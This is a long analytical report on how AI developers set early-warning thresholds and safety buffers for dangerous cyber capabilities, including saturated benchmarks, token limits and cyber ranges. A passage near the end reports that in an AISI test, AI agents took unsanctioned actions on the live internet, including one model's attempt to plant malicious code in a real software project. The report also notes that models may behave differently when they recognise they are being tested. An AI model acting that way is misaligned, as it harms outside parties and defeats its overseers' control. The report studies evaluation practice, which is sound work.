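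In 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts. For models just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could now limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were ready. This reduces G for those models, so the company doesn't need a very large buffer for every model.

### Why compute became a poor yardstick

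Effective compute mainly describes pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2023, Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text. The 2024 definition also started from the performance of a pretrained model. But developers increasingly improved models after pretraining, by training them to reason and use tools. Anthropic had no good way to convert those gains into effective compute, so it counted them in months instead.

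A sixfold buffer offers little protection against gains that the scale does not register, such as an improvement mainly in hacking.

The pace of progress can also change. Anthropic illustrates this in its current policy when defining a dramatic acceleration of AI research. If each year companies use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold a year. If progress runs at double that rate, effective compute grows 81-fold a year.

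| Growth in a year | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 81 times | 3 times | 9 times |

A company that tests every six months and has a sixfold buffer would have a factor of two to spare at the slower rate. At the faster rate, a model could cross the whole buffer between tests, even if the company made no errors. Anthropic's figures are only an example, but they show that a fixed buffer can become too small when the rate increases. Google's option to test more often or move its alert thresholds is meant for this situation.

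### An example in test scores

A buffer measured in test scores avoids having to convert compute into ability. The scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, a gain of 49 percentage points in three months. If a company tests every quarter, considers a score of 80 per cent dangerous, and expects that another model could improve as fast, it would need to set its alert threshold no higher than 31 per cent.

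Since 80 minus 49 is 31, the warning level has to be below 31 per cent. If the company also allows ten points for measurement and elicitation errors, the level has to be below 21 per cent. GPT-5, which scored 27 per cent in August, would have triggered that warning three months before the jump.

A warning level of 70 per cent could fail to flag a model before it reaches the danger level. A model that scored 69 per cent in one quarter would need only 11 more points to reach the danger level, less than a quarter of what OpenAI's models gained in three months. A 70 per cent level would have flagged the November model at 76 per cent, just before the danger level, but only by luck. A level of 21 per cent may seem far too low, since a model at that level fails almost four out of five challenges, but it leaves room for gains as fast as OpenAI's.

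The calculation is rough because a percentage score is not an even scale. A gain of ten points may take a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. One cause is the way testers count successes. OpenAI has counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. If every challenge were equally hard for the model, its score would depend on its success rate like this:

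| Chance of success in one attempt | Score with 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% | 22% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 93% |

Raising the model's success rate on a single attempt from 2 to 10 per cent adds 50 points to the score, while raising it from 10 to 20 per cent adds only 21. The score can therefore rise sharply and then level off while the model's reliability keeps improving steadily.

The mix of challenges has a similar effect. Suppose 60 of 100 challenges require a model to keep track of a long task. A new technique that lets it do so might raise its score from 25 to 85 per cent in one step. The remaining 15 challenges might need several different skills, and it might be years before models can solve them.

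The company cannot assume that every model might gain 49 points, since a model at 60 per cent has only 40 left to gain. It could instead use odds, the share of challenges solved divided by the share failed. The rise from 27 to 76 per cent multiplied the odds by about 8.6. For a danger level of 80 per cent, dividing the odds by 8.6 gives a warning level of 32 per cent before any allowance for error, close to the 31 per cent that subtraction gives. For a danger level of 95 per cent, the odds method gives 69 per cent and subtraction gives 46. The company would need results from many models to know which method predicts the next jump better.

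The length of the tasks a model can complete may be a more even scale. The UK AI Security Institute measures a cyber task by how long it would take a human expert. The tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster. An August 2025 draft of METR's example framework sets a sample danger level at tasks that would take a typical expert eight hours.

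If task length doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in six months, so a company that tests twice a year needs a warning level below about 4.8 hours. If it doubles every four months, the warning level must be below 2.8 hours. A company that thinks better tools could double the length again should halve these figures. This scale has weaknesses too, because the lengths are expert estimates and a long task can contain a step that is unusually easy for a model. But a company can at least use it to see how its warning level should change as progress speeds up.

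### False alarms and missed warnings

Lowering the warning level reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model but causes more false alarms. Suppose a company tests 100 model versions over several years, and five of them are dangerous. It considers three possible warning levels.

| Warning level | Versions flagged | Dangerous versions flagged | Dangerous versions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
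| 30% | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | 98 | 5 | 0 |

Lowering the level from 60 to 30 per cent adds 23 fuller assessments and catches the two dangerous versions that the company would otherwise have missed. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous version is, say, 50 times as bad as doing an unnecessary assessment. Lowering it again to 10 per cent adds another 63 assessments and catches no further dangerous versions. If each assessment takes about a month, the length Anthropic hoped for in 2024, those 63 would take more than five years of specialists' working time.

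A real company doesn't have a table like this when it chooses a warning level, because it has seen few dangerous models, if any. It has to estimate the gain and the error, and cautious estimates can push the level so low that every new model triggers it. Staff then can't use the warning to tell which models need attention, and it becomes in effect a rule that every model must have a fuller assessment. Such a rule may be sensible if the company has the resources to follow it.

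*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) tested 18 models against "yellow lines" (early warnings) and "red lines" (intolerable risk). Most of the models had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none had crossed the one for cyberattacks. A developer whose next model also crossed the persuasion line would therefore learn little about how it differed from the others. The cyberattack line could still separate a more dangerous model from the rest, but that alone does not show that the line is low enough to give a warning in time.

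The right warning level also depends on what the company must do after a warning. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, even a false alarm could stop training. Stopping protects well against a real danger, but it makes false alarms very disruptive, which gives the company a reason to set the warning level high. Google currently responds with an analysis and a plan, so it can set a lower level.

A company can use several warning levels to avoid choosing between the two. A low score might lead only to harder tests, a higher one to expert red-teaming and work on safeguards, and a still higher one to a pause. In 2023, Anthropic similarly suggested starting with a simple multiple-choice test and running a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well. The last level before the threshold still has to satisfy the inequality if the company relies on it to prevent a model from becoming dangerous unnoticed.

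More frequent tests also reduce G, which allows a higher warning level. If scores rose steadily, testing monthly instead of quarterly would reduce a gain of 49 points to about 16. But a new technique can produce most of a quarter's improvement at once, so a company cannot safely divide the gain by three. It should also test whenever it introduces such a technique. However, rushed tests can increase E, which is why Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six in 2024.

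### How the companies' buffers compare

The three companies started with rules based largely on computation and now rely mostly on scores, dates and judgement.

| Framework | Unit | Size of the buffer | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Effective compute | 6 times, with tests every 4 times or 3 months | Whether the rule is consistent, but not the company's compute figures |
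| OpenAI Beta (2023) | Effective compute for the schedule, forecasts for the warning | Not stated | Little |
| Google 1.0 (2024) | Effective compute and time | 6 times or 3 months, the same as the testing interval | Whether the rule is consistent, but not the company's compute figures |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 to 2025) | Effective compute and time for the schedule, judgement for the distance | "Sufficiently" far below the threshold | Whether Anthropic admits to missing a deadline |
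| OpenAI version 2 (2025) | Test scores | No deliberate buffer | Published scores, but usually not the warning level |
| Google 3.1 (2026) | Scores and expert judgement | "Marginally" below the CCL | Whether Google reports an alert, but not how far the level is from the CCL |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | Time and judgement | None for cyber | Whether Risk Reports appear on time |

Only Anthropic's 2023 rule gives enough numbers to show that the buffer was larger than the testing interval. However, Anthropic had not yet developed tests for cyber misuse when it published the rule. Outsiders also could not measure the effective compute of a model in training, so they could check the rule's arithmetic but not whether Anthropic followed the rule.

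Google's current rule is meant to meet the condition, but people outside Google can't tell whether it does because they don't know the threshold, the expected gain or the allowance for error. OpenAI's indicator thresholds are scores fixed in advance, so they are easier to turn into a checkable rule, but they include no deliberate buffer.

Time is the easiest unit for outsiders to check, but it is a weak substitute for a buffer. If Anthropic publishes a Risk Report exactly six months after the last one, outsiders can tell that it kept to its schedule, but not how much its models' hacking skills could have improved in that time.

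*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compares Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance. It recommends that independent auditors verify individual test results as well as testing methods, starting at ASL-3 instead of ASL-4. If the same approach were applied to a safety buffer, an auditor could see a model's scores and the warning level without the company having to publish its hacking challenges.

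Anderson-Samways and colleagues also tentatively proposed setting the thresholds themselves in terms of risk. In a survey they cite, the highest risk that regulators and industries tolerated of an accident killing at least 1,000 people ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. They suggested a limit in this range for ASL-4 and one about 100 times lower for ASL-3, which would define the gap between the two levels in terms of expected harm. But companies would need to convert test results into probabilities of catastrophe, which the paper says is difficult for Anthropic's test of autonomy. For now, a buffer in scores or task length is easier to use.

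### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must run lighter tests, which can be automated, at suitable trigger points that they define themselves. They must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for possible improvements after the assessment (G) and for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability (E). The Code does not set a size for the margin or a fixed distance between trigger points.

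METR's example framework, which draws mainly on the Code, shows how a developer might fill in these details. It includes light tests at each doubling of effective compute, an interval METR chose as an example, and after each phase of later training. In the earlier example, where training with hacking tools added an uncounted doubling, the company would test the model as soon as that phase ended, without waiting for compute to increase fourfold.

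In METR's example, the developer also carries out a full assessment before release and whenever the model changes materially. It repeats the assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the repeat if the model hasn't changed since the developer's last report to the EU AI Office, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the current model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been assessed.

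The space METR leaves for a developer to justify its trigger points would be a good place to state the buffer. A developer could give its warning level, the largest gain it expects before the next test, and its allowance for error. The public might see only a summary, but the AI Office could compare these figures with the results in the next report. If a model had improved more than the developer expected, the office could ask for a larger buffer or more frequent tests.

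## When does an early-warning test stop warning?

A safety buffer only helps if the test can still show how close a model is to the threshold. By late 2026, many cyber tests could no longer show this because the leading models passed almost everything in them. Other tests measured skills that don't correspond well to those used in real attacks, or gave models too little time and too few tools to show their full ability. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes its score a poorer guide to what it would do elsewhere.

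### How quickly tests run out

Saturation is the easiest of these failures to see. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that AI systems went from solving 6 per cent of ordinary capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges to over 75 per cent within twenty months. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 per cent of the Cybench challenges in a single attempt. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, said in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that the company had concluded by the end of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated".

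Private tests have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time with the same limit. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length.

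This also makes it harder to decide how large a buffer should be. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for task length from eight months to 4.7 months. The two newer models then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks were also too short to measure the newest models precisely. A developer choosing a warning level then would have known that models were improving faster than expected, but not how much faster.

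Cyber ranges have lasted only a little longer. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model finished one of the institute's two ranges, and a newer version soon finished both. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every completed run. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

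GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released two months before GPT-6 Astra, never solved Zero Energy. The success rate went from zero to 100 per cent from one leading OpenAI model to the next. A developer that counted only completed attacks would have had no intermediate score to act on. Counting the stages a model completes, as AISI did on an older range, might have given some warning.

### Knowledge questions and hands-on hacking

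Several studies have found that models do far better on multiple-choice questions about hacking than on practical tasks. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to extract the technical knowledge from 1,084 written solutions to hacking competition challenges and turn it into 1,996 single-choice questions. They then made an open-ended version of each question by removing the answer options. A typical question asks which command would reveal whether a hidden folder contains a certain file when the attacker can see only whether each command succeeds.

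GPT-4o answered 88 per cent of the single-choice questions correctly but only 51 per cent of the open-ended ones. The other four models also scored 34 to 50 percentage points lower when they had to produce an answer instead of recognising one. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares GPT-4o's 88 per cent with its 19.5 per cent success rate on actual CTF tasks, which it attempted without a system for looking up relevant information. In logs from earlier studies, Ji and colleagues saw models choose the right method and then fail because they could not install a software library or debug their own script.

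These were older models, but a later study found a similar gap. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested each model on both CyberMetric, a set of 4,500 multiple-choice questions, and 35 Cybench challenges.

| Model | CyberMetric questions | Cybench challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 10% |
| alias0 | 88% | 14% |
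| alias1 | 89% | 31% |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which makes the two alias models, but the comparison between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B doesn't depend on those models. GPT-5 solved almost three times as many challenges as Qwen3-32B but scored one point lower on the questions. A developer that had set its warning level at 88 per cent on the questions would have flagged Qwen3-32B but not GPT-5.

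The questions can still be useful for screening despite the gap between knowledge and practice, as long as a low score reliably shows that a model lacks the dangerous ability. There is some evidence that a lack of cyber knowledge limits what models can do. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) used 11,050 multiple-choice questions to find gaps in models' knowledge. Filling those gaps improved the correction of earlier wrong answers by up to 84 per cent across three other benchmarks. But those benchmarks covered only two kinds of cybersecurity task, so they don't show how much knowledge a model needs for an attack.

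The greater problem is that few models now get a low score. *CyberCertBench* (2026) found that even smaller models correctly answered nearly all the easy and medium questions in two established question sets. Such questions no longer help screen frontier models, because every new model would score high and need the next test anyway. They could still show that some small or specialised models don't need the next test, if the developer has checked that models with low scores also fail practical tasks.

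For weaker models, a saturated CTF set may still be the better choice. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, on the 40 Cybench challenges, and each solved between 17 and 27 per cent. These scores clearly place the four well behind the best models, which Cybench can no longer separate. The report attributes the low scores to the limitations of "frontier LLMs", but Opus 4.6 had already solved nearly all of Cybench by then.

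CTF challenges have a similar weakness at a higher level, because most test one skill at a time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded every time in isolated challenges on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94 and 85 per cent on them, so these tests showed much less of the difference between the models than the long attack scenarios did.

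### How testers can underestimate a model

A hard, realistic test can still give no warning if the model lacks the tools it needs to show what it can do. Ji and colleagues built a system that lets a model look up hacking techniques and use interactive tools. The system raised the number of challenges solved in one set of 100 from 39 to 73. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviewed several such benchmarks and found that in each, adding agent software made more difference than moving to the next generation of model.

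The token limit in a test has also become important. Older models usually got stuck early, so raising the limit mostly wasted money. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, found that models released from about November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

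AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the token allowance adds roughly the same number of percentage points, which in this example would be a little over five. A developer with a warning level of 20 per cent would therefore get a warning only if its test allowed the model about 14 million tokens or more.

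Cost is a poor reason to stop a test run early. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, testing 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. But the cost rises quickly for the hardest tasks, because each equal gain in the success rate requires twice as many tokens as the last. AISI suggests plotting the success rate against the number of tokens. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

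AISI's estimates of task length use a limit of only 2.5 million tokens and simple agent software, so that results stay comparable over time and the tests don't become too easy. These restrictions make sense for measuring a trend, but using them to clear a model would be dangerous. An old test could still look useful only because the developer had made the model perform worse than it would for an attacker.

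*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, argues more broadly that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". It recommends treating the model, its tools, the software around it and its degree of autonomy as a single system. The studies of agent software and token limits support this.

### The opposite error in cyber ranges

Cyber ranges can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The ranges that AISI used for Mythos Preview had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so a model could scan every machine on the network, try hundreds of passwords and repeat a failed attack until it worked.

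Several capability thresholds concern well-defended targets. For example, OpenAI also rates a model Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Success in a poorly defended range cannot show that a model has reached that level, although a range is the obvious way to test for it. The Frontier Model Forum says there is little agreement on what counts as good security practice, so two companies could call quite different networks "hardened".

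Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to measure how much defenders matter by running an AI attacker against several simulated networks, first undefended and then with AI agents that strengthened the machines, watched for intruders and responded to attacks. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defence and none against the best defensive set-up. On a military-style network, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. The defence was less effective on a company network, where it slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed, but the attacker still took over about half as many machines as before.

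The results suggest that undefended ranges can greatly overstate what a model could do against an alert organisation. But the defenders had advantages that many real security teams lack. In one set-up, a single agent had full control of every machine and could strengthen all of them at once. The attacker had only 60 minutes in the experiments with flags. The figures for the two flag networks come from the most effective defence, so they don't show how an average defender would do. Employees of companies that sell AI security tools or cyber ranges co-wrote the paper.

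Irregular's tests suggest the same. Astra was much better than Sol at breaking in but hardly better at evasion, or avoiding detection, where it scored 52 per cent to Sol's 51. A range that doesn't penalise detectable activity wouldn't show this and could exaggerate the difference between the two models.

Zero Energy is more realistic than AISI's earlier ranges but still has no security team watching. A mistake in its set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released version. The result is still important. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

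Cyber ranges without defenders can overestimate a model's capability. That does little harm at the warning stage, but in the fuller assessment it could lead a company to restrict a useful model or delay it for months. These ranges therefore work better as an early warning than as proof that a model has crossed a threshold.

### The risk of making tests realistic

More realistic tests can endanger people who aren't part of them. AISI gave models internet access in its cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to put malicious code into a real software project, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

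Poor test design contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in other runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had no monitoring built for the test, so it learned of the problem only when its general security systems detected unusual traffic.

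AISI responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work, with tighter control of internet access and real-time monitoring. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical and released it in the meantime. One careless test can therefore interrupt outside testing just when a new model makes it most necessary.

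### What a company can do after a model passes

Once a model passes a test, that test can no longer help show that the model is below the capability threshold. The company can then build a harder test, ask experts to judge, or declare that it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

Failing a harder test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the test's tasks are still easier than the attacks the threshold describes. If a company is worried about attacks on ordinary hospitals but its new test requires breaking into a military network, a model could fail the test and still be able to attack a hospital. In practice, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range even though OpenAI had already rated it High. Failing that range would therefore be no reason to place a model below High, but it might help to show that a model is below Critical.

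As models approach a threshold, fewer screening tests are useful. A test has to be hard enough that the model might fail it, but no harder than the dangerous ability. Eventually, the only test that meets both conditions is close to a real attack and needs the same expert time and precautions as the fuller assessment. At that point, the screening test has served its purpose, and replacing it with ever harder ones would only delay the decision.

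The three companies have used these options differently.

| | Harder test | Expert judgement | "Cannot rule out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Replaced single-skill challenges with end-to-end attacks | Experts interpret scores and review the transcripts | A standard designation, used for Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI | Rebuilt a browser test with newer flaws | Experts supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | A provisional finding for Astra, which became a firm one |
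| Anthropic | Moved from CTFs to real software such as Firefox | Staff judged Mythos Preview too risky for general release | No cyber threshold to which it could apply |

Harder tests make it possible to keep measuring progress, but they take work to build and may not last. Google's end-to-end attacks went from unsolved to fully solved in about eleven months. OpenAI rebuilt its browser test with recent flaws, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39 per cent on the new version, compared with 100 per cent on the original. The gap may be partly because the new flaws were harder and partly because Astra had memorised old ones in training. Either way, the new version left room to measure improvement. But it will age too, because future models will have been trained on text about those flaws, so OpenAI would have to keep rebuilding it.

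Experts can judge things that a score doesn't measure, such as whether an exploit would work on the version of a browser that people actually use. But these specialists are scarce, and outsiders can seldom check their judgement. Relying on their judgement also leaves a company free to decide differently next time, as Anthropic could after restricting Mythos Preview.

Saying "cannot rule out" is quick and protects against weaknesses in the tests, but Google and OpenAI use the phrase somewhat differently. Google uses it as a standard designation that a model can keep indefinitely. OpenAI applied it to Astra while testing continued, and within a month replaced it with the statement that "we now believe Astra meets" the Critical threshold, as quoted by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. OpenAI had earlier treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on similar grounds, without definite proof, and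 kept that rating.

The companies' use of the same words therefore doesn't mean that Argon and Astra are equally dangerous. Google applied them to a threshold about the extra harm expected from attackers who use the model, while OpenAI applied them to one about attacks the model carries out unaided on many hardened systems. The evidence also differed. Google's main published result was a perfect score on simulated attacks, while OpenAI also showed new attacks on real software.

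When a company adds safeguards against attackers because it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, those safeguards can also block some users' legitimate security work. A "cannot rule out" finding also provides little information about later models, because a company that cannot show one model is below a threshold probably won't be able to show it for a more capable successor either. Google and OpenAI also have no higher cyber threshold left to warn about.

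These costs give a company a reason to prefer a harder test that its model will fail. So far, there is little sign that Google or OpenAI has switched to harder tests to avoid safeguards. Google developed its end-to-end attacks before its models had solved all the old challenges, and OpenAI's rebuilt test strengthened the case for rating Astra Critical. But if a company replaced a test right after a model passed it, then used the new test to clear the model, outsiders would have good reason to ask whether the new test was too hard.

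### Do the proposed remedies work?

The most common proposal is to build ranges with active defences. AISI plans to add active monitoring, real-time responses, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues show that defenders can make a range much harder for an attacker, but they were done months before Astra, and nobody has yet shown that such ranges would withstand models of that class. Zero Energy shows that stronger security controls are not enough on their own.

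Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defended ranges to last longer because both sides benefit from better AI models. This may keep scores away from 100 per cent, but it can also hide a growing threat. An attacker that improves alongside the defender might succeed 40 per cent of the time in two successive years while becoming far more dangerous to an organisation that hasn't improved its defences. A developer could avoid this by keeping one defender unchanged to compare models and adding a stronger one as a separate test.

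Evaluators can also make tests more realistic by using a real system with its owner's permission. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several problems. A test like this is useful even if it reveals nothing about a threshold. But it measures how well a model finds weaknesses with the owner's help, and few owners would let a model attack a system that people depend on.

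Outside evaluators can use challenges the developer has never seen, and they have less reason than the developer to want a good result. CSIS recommends that Congress fund secure cyber ranges and access for independent evaluators, and that agencies buying frontier systems require repeated tests and incident reports. According to Axios, American agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

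Outside testing has a mixed record. AISI and Irregular have discovered important things about models, including how much they gain from larger token allowances. But outside testers depend on the developer for enough time and the right version of the model. Irregular had too little time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and AISI did not at first have the right version of Mythos Preview. AISI's results on Zero Energy came out almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The public learned a good deal about the model from them, but too late for a warning before release.

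Evidence from real attacks does not depend on whether a simulation is realistic. Booz Allen cites the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the break-in at Hugging Face, and reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in August 2026. Axios also mentioned what researchers believe was the first documented ransomware operation run by an AI agent. In a less serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 helped a hacker issue free backstage passes to a music festival.

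Such cases prove that some AI systems can do harm outside a test, but they come too late to prevent the first attack. They also vary greatly in severity, and a break-in at a ticketing website is little evidence about whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A lack of known cases is weak reassurance, since victims may not discover an attack or know that an AI model was involved.

Real attacks are most useful for checking early-warning tests. After a serious incident, a developer can run its tests on the model involved, with the same tools and number of tokens that the attacker used. If the model scores below the warning level, the level is too high or the test measures the wrong skills. If it scores above the level only with the attacker's tools, earlier testing underestimated its ability.
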